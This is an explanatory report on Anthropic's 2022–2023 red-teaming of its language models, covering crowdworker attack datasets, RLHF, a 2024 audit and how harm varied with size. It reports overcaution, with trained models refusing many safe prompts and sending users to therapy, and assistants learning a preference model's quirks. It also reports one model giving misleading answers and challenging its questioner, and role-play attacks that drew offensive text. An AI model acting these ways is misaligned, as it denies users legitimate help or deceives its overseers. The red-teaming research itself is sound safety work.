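# Anthropic's red-teaming and early biosecurity evaluations, 2022 to 2023

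## What Anthropic was testing, and why

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. In 2022 and 2023 the AI company Anthropic did this to its own language models, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. It began with crowdworkers, people hired through online platforms for short paid tasks, who tried to get abusive or dangerous replies from the models. Later it brought in specialists in biological security to find out whether a model could provide enough information to help someone make a weapon. The two exercises measure different things, so a reassuring result on one is weak evidence about the other, even though both involve a person typing into a chat window and judging the replies.

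Anthropic says it was founded at the beginning of 2021, and in April 2022 it had around 40 people in San Francisco. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run it, had been vice-presidents at the AI laboratory OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Anthropic (2021) listed OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 among its team's earlier research when it raised its first $124 million.

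Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about AI would build large models. Large models differ in kind from small ones, some safety methods work only on large ones, and researchers can learn how a safety method changes with size only by trying it at several sizes. Anthropic also conceded that this sort of safety research could speed up the release of the technology it worries about.

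### From web text to assistant

The early papers use a family of seven research models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes them as ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, with each model roughly four times the size of the one before. They share a design and training text, so if the largest behaves differently from the smallest, size is the likely reason.

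A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The remaining error is called the loss. Askell and colleagues trained on 400 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and internet books, and about a tenth of the data was Python code. Text on that scale includes insults and chemistry, and a model trained on it will learn some of both.

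Such a model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions, let alone to answer them decently. Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a real attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest one gives accurate information and states its confidence accurately, so that, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and refuses to aid a dangerous act, ideally even when the user has disguised the request. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that people and cultures disagree about what counts as harmful, and that the criteria conflict when someone asks for help with something bad.

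The researchers' simplest method was to place a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's text. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models still often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because of the character the prompt described. The researchers could also train a model to act as though the prompt were always there, which they called context distillation.

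Human judgement came in with the next step. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The worker picked one and carried on. From these choices the researchers trained a second model, the preference model, which reads a conversation and gives the latest reply a score. Only differences between scores have a meaning. If reply A scores r(A) and reply B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

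P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal preference scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Bai and colleagues also compared whole models using Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. A one-point difference in preference score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

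Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then puts the preference model to work as a judge. The assistant model writes a reply to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the assistant's parameters towards replies that score well. Bai and colleagues ran this over some 500,000 prompts, most of them written by another language model. They subtracted a small penalty from the score as the assistant drifted away from its starting point:

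total reward = preference score − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Anthropic's researchers set λ to 0.001, so low that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Rejection sampling is a cheaper alternative that doesn't change the assistant's parameters. The model writes several replies, usually 16 in this work, and the user sees the one the preference model scores highest.

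This work depends on what crowdworkers can notice. Bai and colleagues mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not expect them to check facts. The workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, and the preference model learned the same weakness from their choices. In one test that the researchers wrote, it strongly favoured a confident but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections over a reply that admitted not knowing.

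Red-teaming used the same interface with the opposite instructions. Workers tried to provoke harmful replies, such as by asking for help planning a bank robbery or goading the model into toxic language, and at each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies. The conversations became one of the datasets that Anthropic later published.

A model can do very well on harmlessness by saying that it can't answer hostile prompts, which takes little more than recognising them. Some of the earlier RLHF models told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to training too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and partly to their own data. Workers had always chosen the worse reply, so they never showed the model what a good answer to a bad request looks like. Preference models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much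 worse than chance at judging the other, though larger models did better when trained on a mixture of both.

### Why probe a model before releasing it

Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, February 2022) argues that developers can only partly predict what a model will do from its size and training. It starts from scaling laws. When developers increase a model's size, training data and computing power together, its loss falls along a power law (a straight line when both axes are logarithmic) over several orders of magnitude. Performance averaged over many tasks tends to improve too. A company can therefore estimate fairly well what a bigger model will cost and how much better it will be in general.

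Particular abilities can improve abruptly as models grow. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, but accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. DeepMind's Gopher model scored under 30% on a broad multiple-choice examination at every size below 6 billion parameters, where guessing would give 25%, and reached 60% at 280 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare a single task, which is a tiny part of everything a model can write, to a single day's weather, which is far less steady than seasonal averages.

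The evidence for these abrupt jumps is limited. The paper gives three examples and adds that, in Anthropic's experience, such jumps affect a minority of tasks but are not especially rare, an observation the researchers themselves call anecdotal. The scoring may also exaggerate the jumps, because a sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a three-digit answer rises from 43% to 93%, and errors are independent, its accuracy on the whole answer rises from 8% to 80%. The per-digit improvement is steep but much less startling. The distinction may not matter much for safety, since someone who wants to use an answer usually needs all of it to be correct.

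The paper's stronger argument, judging by its evidence, is that chatbots are open-ended. They accept any input, so they may have abilities that no one has thought to look for. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. To illustrate the point with a use that was clearly a bad idea, Ganguli and colleagues asked Anthropic's models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, using records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The 52-billion-parameter model, which was not built for this task, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm that was.

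It was also biased. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the largest model wrongly flagged Black people 2.21 times as often as white people when the prompt mentioned race. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, although COMPAS wrongly flagged a larger share of both groups. The bias grew smoothly with size beyond about 12 billion parameters. So did the toxicity of the models' text, in a separate experiment. Neither jumped abruptly, so a developer who thought to plot either one could have seen it rising.

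A model's outputs are hard to predict even when the input is fixed. When asked to say something offensive, the 52-billion-parameter assistant instead listed offences by other AI systems and got details wrong. When questioned, it gave misleading answers and challenged the questioner's authority.

Together, these properties give developers a reason to build larger models but no reliable way to know in advance what those models will do. Ganguli and colleagues expected companies to release such models anyway, for reasons including money and prestige, and noted that no standards for safe release existed. Among other things, they recommended that developers red-team models before release, using both fixed sets of test questions and extended conversations with people, and plan how to change the model in response. They wanted developers to run red teams in-house and publish their techniques and data.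 They also suggested prizes for outsiders who find repeatable ways to break a system. In its crowdworker study, Anthropic more or less followed its own recommendations.

### Behaviour and knowledge

Red-teaming can test a model's behaviour, specifically whether it does something harmful when a person provokes it. It can also test whether the model has knowledge or skill that would help someone cause a catastrophe.

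How a model behaves and what it knows are separate questions. A small model may produce abusive text on request but be no help to a terrorist, while a large one may politely refuse every improper request and still have dangerous knowledge. Tests of behaviour use the model as users meet it, with its harmlessness training and filters in place. Those safeguards get in the way of testing knowledge, because when a model refuses, testers can't tell whether it could have answered.

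Anthropic (2023) made this distinction in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. The policy's threshold for dangerous capability concerns a model's "underlying knowledge and abilities", whether or not safety features would stop it from sharing them. A separate test before release checks whether the model can cause harm under realistic conditions, with the safeguards on. According to the policy, testing a commercial model can give a false negative because the model may refuse to help with something it can do.

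Anthropic cared about what a model knew, even if the model refused to share it, because its parameters could be stolen. A thief could train the model further, and the company judged that less than 1% of the original training cost would almost certainly be enough to remove the effects of RLHF.

The questions also require different testers. Most people can recognise abuse or an offer to help rob a bank, but only a specialist can judge whether a technical answer about a pathogen is correct and whether it goes beyond what a search engine or textbook already provides. The comparison with existing sources is essential because a model that repeats library material adds little to the danger. The policy uses "catastrophic" only for devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

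Failure to find a problem is hard to interpret in either case. Bai and colleagues said their training work had looked at average behaviour and had not dealt with the worst case. As for knowledge, Anthropic concedes in its policy that no one can yet set a true upper limit on what a model can do. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full capabilities, and a weak effort will make any model look safe.

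### Timeline, April 2022 to September 2023

- April 2022: Bai and colleagues publish their work on RLHF. On 29 April Anthropic announces $580 million in new funding, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.
- Spring 2022: Anthropic trains the first version of its assistant, Claude, and keeps it for safety research.
- Later in 2022: the company publishes its crowdworker red-teaming study.
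- December 2022: Anthropic publicises Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges replies against written principles and so replaces some of the human feedback. Claude was then in closed testing, as The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* reported.
- 8 March 2023: in its statement of core views, Anthropic says it plans to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain capability only if it can meet safety standards.
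- 14 March 2023: Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) offers the assistant more widely, after some months of trials with partners such as Notion and Quora.
- 11 July 2023: Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) announces the next model, which anyone in the United States or Britain can try through a website.
- July 2023: Anthropic publishes a post on expert red-teaming for what it calls frontier threats, which Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes as a core area of the company's research. In the same month Anthropic and other companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
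- 19 September 2023: the Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect. Anthropic (2023) calls it an early iteration and the company's "current best guess".

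## How the crowdworker datasets were made and what they contain

Anthropic's crowdworkers produced two published collections of hostile conversations, which people often confuse, partly because the company put both in the same online repository. The first, the comparison set, belongs to the training paper by Bai and colleagues. Each entry pairs two possible replies at the same point in a conversation and labels the less harmful one. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published the second, the scored-attack set, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. It consists of whole conversations, which they call attacks, with scores attached.

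| | Comparison set | Scored-attack set |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Bai and colleagues | Ganguli and colleagues |
| One entry | Two replies to the same conversation | A whole conversation |
| Red-teaming entries | About 42,000 in the base set | 38,961 |
| Human judgement | Which reply is more harmful | The worker's rating of their own success, from 0 to 4 |
| Models under attack | Almost always one 52-billion-parameter assistant | Twelve models: four types at three sizes |

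The two totals look alike but count different things. A conversation usually gives about four comparisons, so 42,000 red-teaming comparisons represent roughly 10,000 conversations, against 38,961 in the scored-attack set. (Anthropic later reused workers' prompts in training, and a count of prompts is a third thing again.)

The base set also contains 44,000 comparisons from workers who asked for ordinary help. Two later rounds of collection added more data. One used models with rejection sampling and produced 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 red-teaming ones. The other used RLHF models that the researchers updated roughly every week, and it produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming ones. Red-teaming makes up a little over a quarter of all the comparisons, and nearly all of it consists of attacks on the earliest assistant, which had not yet been trained on human feedback.

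### What a worker did

For the scored-attack set, a worker opened a chat window with instructions to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The instructions included a few example topics, and workers were asked to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. The worker typed a short description of the plan, talked to the assistant, usually for up to four turns, and then rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Each paid task consisted of five conversations. The software assigned models at random and didn't show the worker which one was replying.

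At every turn the worker also saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, as in the comparison set. Ganguli and colleagues showed two replies because a language model can answer the same message differently each time, so a second reply gives the worker another chance to find a harmful one. They also wanted the worker's choice because it produces a labelled pair that can help train a preference model.

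The two files therefore differ mainly in what they keep. The comparison set has the pairs of replies, and the scored-attack set has the conversation as it happened, with its ratings. They probably come from one collection effort. Ganguli and colleagues trained their preference model on pairs from attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted assistant, which is why 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks, or 46%, target that model. The base comparison set comes from a distilled version of the same assistant. Both papers also include a survey of 115 workers with identical figures. Collection for the scored-attack set ran from November 2021 to June 2022, so it was well under way when the training paper came out in April 2022. Neither paper reports how many conversations the two sets share, so if a model is trained on one set and tested on the other, some of the test conversations may also be in the training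 data.

Workers could show how strongly they preferred a reply, and Bai and colleagues applied an extra filter to the comparison set by removing every comparison with the weakest preference. They gave the rest equal weight, so a pair with one appalling reply and one mild reply counts the same as a pair in which the worker saw a modest difference.

### Who the workers were

Bai and colleagues began with American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, who held the site's "master" qualification. Spot checks had suggested that workers in the general and international pools wrote worse conversations, though the researchers didn't study this systematically. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers read their work and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They theorized that people who write well would also judge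 replies well. They banned a few people for very poor work but never selected anyone based on the accuracy of their labels.

The researchers were in daily contact over Slack with a "select" group of around 30 workers, about half of them from the freelancing site Upwork. A larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers received mainly red-teaming tasks, on a less regular schedule. Much of the hostile data may therefore come from people the researchers knew less well.

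Ganguli and colleagues report that 324 workers contributed to the scored-attack set, all in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. The researchers found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which put hourly pay at or above California's $15 minimum wage. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

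Here too, a few people did most of the work. About 50 of them wrote some 80% of the attacks, so the collection, though large, mostly reflects what they thought of trying. The 115 people who answered the survey were not representative of the country. About two thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, and none was under 25. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether different demographic groups attacked the models differently.

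Paying by the set also rewarded speed. Some workers used a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group, and changed only the letter and the group. Ganguli and colleagues warn that many of the attacks are therefore redundant.

Before designing the work, which involved writing and reading unpleasant things, the researchers interviewed people who had managed content moderation at technology companies. Workers saw specific warnings and chose their own topics. The researchers gave the potentially riskier job of reading other people's attacks only to Upwork workers, who were paid by the hour, could preview and skip conversations, and had a shared Slack channel. In a well-being survey with a scale from 0 to 4, these reviewers averaged 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive". These results are good, but they come from 49 optional responses by a pool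 of 15 people, and anyone who disliked the work could have stopped doing it.

### Deciding what counts as harm

Neither team gave workers a definition of "harmful". Bai and colleagues wanted to test whether their training methods worked, regardless of the values involved, and they hoped that the variety and wisdom of the crowd would make their dataset as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. Ganguli and colleagues called harm complex and subjective, and let each worker judge it by choosing between two replies.

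Partway through the project, the researchers gave the select group some hints in a Slack message. They suggested asking nonsensical questions, such as why machine screws are important when cooking pasta, to see whether the model would correct them. They also suggested treating confident inaccuracy as harmful, so a response marked harmful in the comparison set may contain a racial slur or a factual error.

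How much did people agree? When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they matched the workers about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two replies would match 50% of the time, so the agreement beyond chance is

(0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bai and colleagues call this poor and note that similar projects had done better. The figure does not describe red-teaming alone, because the sample came from a pool in which helpfulness comparisons outnumber red-teaming ones by more than two to one. The researchers also suspected that they had drawn an unusually hard sample, since their preference models did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

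Even so, the largest preference model, which was trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This would be expected if individual workers make random errors that partly cancel out over tens of thousands of examples. Using many examples doesn't correct errors that most workers share, such as a preference for confident falsehoods.

The team also tried having workers review each other. This failed as a quality check because workers who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores, even though their conversations were often the ones the researchers most wanted.

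Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement more directly for the scored-attack set. They had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attacks, half on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model and half on the RLHF model of the same size. Fleiss's kappa, which is also 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, was 0.32 among the three reviewers and the original worker on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) or failure, and to at most 0.55 when they left out the original worker. They describe these results as poor to fair agreement.

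A single rating in the file is weak evidence that a conversation was harmful, although an average over hundreds of ratings can still be informative. Anthropic seems to have reached the same conclusion. When it later tested whether language models could recognise harmful behaviour, it used only conversations that both the worker and an independent reviewer had rated at the very bottom or the very top of the harmfulness scale (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). The balanced test set had 254 conversations.

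### What the attacks were about

Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks. Their ratings cluster at 0 and 4, with more at 0, so most workers thought they had either clearly failed or clearly succeeded. The ratings don't measure how serious the harm was, so a worker could give a 4 for getting the assistant to insult someone as readily as for getting advice on violence.

Each conversation also has an automatic score, which is the lowest rating the preference model gave to any of the assistant's replies. On average, the score is lower when workers reported more success, but it varies widely at every level of reported success. It is not an independent check on the workers' ratings, because the preference model was trained on harmlessness judgments from the same workforce.

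The three reviewers also tagged the subject of each attack in the sample of 1,000, choosing up to two tags from a list of 20. The most common were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Of these, attacks involving non-violent unethical behaviour had the highest success rate. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that such attacks are subtler, which is plausible, since a request for help with a lie looks much like one for help with an awkward email. Terrorism and organised crime, child abuse and self-harm were among the rarer subjects. Reviewers also often used the tag "other", so a fair number of attacks did not fit the 20 categories.

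To map the whole collection, the researchers turned each conversation into a list of numbers taken from inside the 52-billion-parameter model and plotted similar conversations near one another. In one group of 916 attacks, crowdworkers tried to obtain personal information such as addresses and identity numbers. A small group contained clever attempts to draw out misinformation, and another concerned cruelty to animals. Requests for advice on general violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language.

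A problem's absence from the dataset is poor evidence that the model didn't have it. The models had learned from Python code, but the researchers found no attack that asked for a harmful program. When Anthropic's staff attacked the models informally, they found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, and they report that the published data lacks attack types they had found in-house. Nothing in the workers' task prevented either kind of attack.

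For the later work on biology, the most important gap is that Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether workers who asked for instructions for making bombs or illegal drugs could tell a correct answer from a plausible but false one. A worker might have rated a useless answer a 4. The researchers proposed bringing in outside organisations with specialist knowledge, or at least letting workers flag the attacks that needed it.

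### Release and its risks

When the training paper appeared in April 2022, only the helpfulness comparisons were public, and Anthropic promised to release the harmlessness data later. The scored-attack set followed in August. In the repository, each line of the comparison files has two texts, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Each entry in the scored-attack file contains the transcript, both kinds of score, the model's type and size, the worker's description of the plan and an anonymous number for the worker. Anthropic says the data is meant for research, "especially research that can make models less harmful".

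Anthropic's two research teams gave rather different arguments for releasing their data. Bai and colleagues treat data on human preferences as a public good. In their view, outsiders need the data to check a company's safety claims or build on its methods. They argue that companies that withhold it to protect user privacy should collect safety data separately from commercial data. They also suggest that an independent body with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might write such datasets, so that private firms don't decide alone how an assistant should behave. Language models can do harm, they write, but this argument against release doesn't seem to apply to alignment data.

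That last claim is too strong because, as their own paper explains, anyone who can train a model to score well on harmlessness can reverse the sign of the score and train it to score badly. Researchers working on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, once did this because of a bug.

The first drawback Ganguli and colleagues list is that someone could use the attacks to train a deliberately harmful model. In June 2022 an independent researcher had trained a chatbot on posts from a notoriously offensive internet forum and released it, which showed both how easy this was and that people who want to do it have other sources of text. Ganguli and colleagues also list harm to readers from offensive content, the chance that attackers learn of weaknesses in systems already in use, personal information that might remain in the text, and bad publicity for Anthropic from people quoting the nastiest examples.

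In favour of release, the researchers cited the value of a large dataset to people who could not afford to make their own. The workers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. They said the dataset was about ten times the size of the nearest comparable public one and, as far as they knew, the only one with attacks on a model that had RLHF safety training. They also consulted academic experts and representatives of three companies already deploying language models, and these people generally favoured release.

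Anthropic took modest precautions when it released the data. Researchers used an automatic filter to find text resembling addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers, and removed every conversation it flagged, but warned that it might have missed some. The model had invented at least some of the personal details, including an address that did not exist. Anthropic withheld the preference model that produced the harmlessness scores, but placed no restrictions on who could download the data.

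Other companies had chosen not to release such data. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper on Google's chatbot of that name, describes workers holding similar provocative conversations after a reminder that the data would stay inside the company. Anthropic told its workers that it might publish their conversations without their names. Ganguli and colleagues were uneasy about having decided largely on their own to release the data, and wanted a neutral forum where companies could work out shared rules.

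A release like this is hard to withdraw. In August 2026, the Indian government's AI data portal, AIKosh, still listed the comparison data under the permissive MIT licence on a page titled *Anthropic HH-RLHF*.

### The 2024 audit

By 2024 other researchers had used the comparison set to train more than 200 models. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), from McGill University and the Quebec AI institute Mila, audited the dataset. They read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then took a random tenth of the 42,000 red-teaming comparisons and judged the reply in each that the dataset marks as the harmless choice.

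| Category | What the preferred reply does | Share of about 4,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Produces nonsense, repeats the question, fails to understand or asks for more detail | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or voices harmful opinions about minorities | 43.7% |

With a sample this size, chance would move these figures by only a point or two. The labels are a larger source of uncertainty, because only one auditor labelled each conversation and people often disagree about this sort of material. But even if the auditors misjudged many cases, acceptable replies would still be a small minority.

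The workers' task helps explain the result. They picked the more harmful of two replies, and the dataset labels the other one "chosen", though nobody had judged it good. The conversation then continued from the more harmful reply, so by the third or fourth turn both options came from an assistant that might already have been going along with the worker. That assistant had no training on human feedback and may seldom have offered a good refusal to prefer.

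"Acceptable" is also a stricter test than "harmless", since a reply of random punctuation is harmless but not acceptable. About 56% of the preferred replies were harmless if unhelpful ones are included, but most of these were harmless only because the model had failed to answer.

Bai and colleagues collected relative judgements because a preference model learns from the difference between two replies, so it can still learn which of two bad replies is worse. Asking for the worse reply also let workers push a conversation as far as it would go, which suited the red-teaming study. In early versions of the experiment, workers instead had to provoke the model and then pick the least harmful reply. They sometimes got confused and often made mistakes.

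Bai and colleagues acknowledged two years before the audit that asking workers to choose the worse reply had made it difficult to train an assistant that was both helpful and harmless. They had hoped for something like a hostage negotiator, a model that explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the person out of it. They partly compensated by using more helpfulness prompts in training, planned to have workers choose the best reply in future, and advised others to do the same. The audit measured this weakness and found it worse than a reader of their paper would probably have guessed.

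The auditors also object to the open definition of harm. They grouped the workers' prompts by subject and found topics ranging from violent crime to a question about what one would write with alphabet soup. The dataset has no labels for severity, so training gives both the same weight. Anthropic can fairly reply that it wanted variety, and some of the odd questions may come from workers following its advice to ask nonsense. Even so, someone who downloads the file could mistake every line for an example of serious harm.

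To test what models learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, chosen because they had no extensive safety training. They then tested the models on XSTest, a published set of safe and unsafe prompts designed to catch needless refusals. After training on the helpfulness data alone, the models refused at most 1.4% of the unsafe prompts. When the training also included the red-teaming data, they refused 44% to 63% of the unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of the safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of one model's answers, up from 0.1%.

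Refusals were more common for prompts about some groups than others. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming half of the data, and "old" and "young" in the helpfulness half. The auditors took XSTest's prompts about discrimination and swapped in 50 identity terms. One model then refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. A model that has learned to treat a group's name as a sign of danger is also harmful, but a test that counted only toxic replies would not detect that harm.

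The experiment can't show that Anthropic's models behaved this way. Anthropic's largest model was far bigger than the auditors' models, and size had helped Bai and colleagues' preference models cope with the mixed data. The auditors also first trained their models to imitate the "chosen" replies, including every "I don't understand", whereas Anthropic trained its assistants to score well with a preference model rather than to imitate those replies. Early assistants that sent unhappy users to a therapist suggest that they could still learn that a non-answer scores well.

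The link to identity terms is also less certain than the refusals themselves. When the auditors removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms, two of the three models refused fewer safe prompts and the third refused slightly more. All three also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the improvement may come from training on less red-teaming data.

Finally, Chehbouni and colleagues criticize how other researchers have used the training paper by Bai and colleagues. They surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite it and found that fewer than half were about safety. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness or a performance cost of safety training. Chehbouni and colleagues say researchers had come to treat the trade-off as inevitable whatever the data, although Bai and colleagues had attributed part of it to how they collected their own data.

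## How harm varied with model size and training method

When a crowdworker gets a model to produce something vile, the model may have been too small to recognise a bad request, or its developers may never have trained it to refuse. Ganguli and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with an experiment. They took models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and prepared four types at each size:

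- The plain model received one example of a three-turn conversation, which was enough to make it behave like a chat partner. It had no safety measure and served as the baseline.
- The prompted model received the 14 invented conversations.
- With rejection sampling, the worker saw the two of the prompted model's 16 replies that a preference model ranked least harmful.
- The RLHF model started out as the prompted model and trained against the same preference model.

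Workers attacked each of the twelve models at least 1,100 times:

| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

Workers got a model at random and didn't know which one it was, so they couldn't save their best ideas for a particular model. Even the smallest group, with 1,151 ratings, gives a fairly precise average. Ratings from 0 to 4 can't have a standard deviation much above 2, so the standard error would be about 0.06 at most if the ratings were independent. The true uncertainty is larger because a few workers wrote most of the attacks, and ratings from the same worker aren't independent.

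The researchers paired each assistant with a preference model of its own size. The smallest RLHF model was trained with a preference model of 2.7 billion parameters, and the largest with one almost twenty times bigger. Because the two sizes changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Three measures of harm

The simplest measure is the worker's own rating of success, averaged over all the attacks on a model. Ganguli and colleagues also asked workers how harmful and how actionable the replies were, but they saw no clear signal in the answers and didn't report them. The ratings of actionability would have come closest to what the later biology tests tried to measure.

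The second measure is the automatic score, the preference model's lowest rating of any reply in the conversation. It tends to fall as conversations get longer because there are more replies. The researchers also tried the average rating and found that it made little difference.

For the third measure, reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again, half of them on the prompted model and half on the RLHF model. The ratings show how far people agree about whether an attack succeeded, but they can't show a trend with size because both models had 52 billion parameters.

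### What the comparison found

Workers reported the least success against the rejection-sampling models. The preference model also scored those models' replies as the least harmful, though the largest RLHF model's replies scored equally well. Size made no clear difference on either measure for the plain, prompted or rejection-sampling models.

Two of these results surprised the researchers, because in their earlier work the 14-conversation prompt had reduced toxic output, especially in the largest model. Against crowdworkers, the prompted models did no better than the plain ones, and at 52 billion parameters the preference model scored the prompted model as somewhat more harmful than the plain one. The earlier test had used a fixed list of text openings, and Ganguli and colleagues suggest that these were less hostile than a person who can respond to what the model writes. If so, a safety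 measure can pass a fixed test and still give almost no protection against someone who is trying to get harmful output.

The lack of a trend with size was also surprising, because larger models had tended to produce more toxic text in Anthropic's previous experiments.

Only the RLHF models changed clearly with size. The larger they were, the less harmful the preference model scored their replies. This became the study's best-known finding, and the abstract describes RLHF models as "increasingly difficult to red team as they scale".

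Models with good average scores still had many harmful conversations. In one published example, a rejection-sampling model answered a harmful question and began to object only as the conversation got worse. In another, an RLHF model kept helping, partly with invented information, before it refused.

### Does the RLHF trend hold up?

The RLHF trend appears in the preference model's scores but not in the workers' ratings, where Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size for any type of model. The abstract doesn't mention this difference, which matters because RLHF trains a model to get high scores from the same preference model. In a footnote, they say they expected the RLHF models to do well on this measure by design.

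Rejection sampling has the same built-in advantage, since the preference model picks the replies. But its success also shows up in the ratings of workers who saw no scores and didn't know which model they were attacking. Those ratings don't support the RLHF size trend.

Bai and colleagues had already studied how far a preference model's scores can drift from the human judgements they are meant to predict. They split their comparison data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained assistants to score well on the first model and used the second to check them. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the second gave lower scores than the first, a sign that the assistants were learning the first model's quirks. When people compared versions of an assistant from different points in training, they found that it had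 improved, but not in line with the preference model's predictions.

Another possible explanation for some of the apparent benefit of size is that the larger models were trained better. Bai and colleagues found that small assistants trained against equally small preference models eventually did poorly when a 52-billion-parameter preference model scored them. Nearly all the comparison data came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small assistants wrote text unlike anything their preference models had learned from, and their training was less stable.

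The evidence for the trend is much weaker than the abstract suggests, though the trend could still be real. People rated their own work on a five-point scale, and such a crude measure could miss a real improvement.

### Comparing models directly

A different approach is to have people compare two models side by side. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, a worker chatted with two models at once, each model wrote one reply per turn, and the worker chose between the replies. The researchers converted the resulting win rates into Elo scores. If model A leads model B by a given number of points, the predicted chance that a worker prefers A's reply is

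P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the chance is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point lead gives a 76% chance. A 100-point lead corresponds to a difference of about 0.57 in preference score.

Elo scores only compare models with each other. If one model helps with 90% of harmful requests and another with 80%, the second may score much higher on harmlessness and still be dangerous. A worker's rating from 0 to 4 is at least meant to describe how a model did by itself.

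### Helpfulness against harmlessness

In Bai and colleagues' experiments, harmlessness training made the assistants safer but somewhat less useful. They computed separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which let them see the tradeoff between the two. Workers found models trained only on helpfulness data far easier to red-team than models trained on both kinds, but preferred the helpfulness-only models when judging helpfulness alone.

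The conflict also appears in the preference models, which did badly on whichever quality their training data neglected. To measure it another way, the researchers kept the data fixed and changed how much weight training gave to errors about harmlessness:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so can apply a different standard to each.

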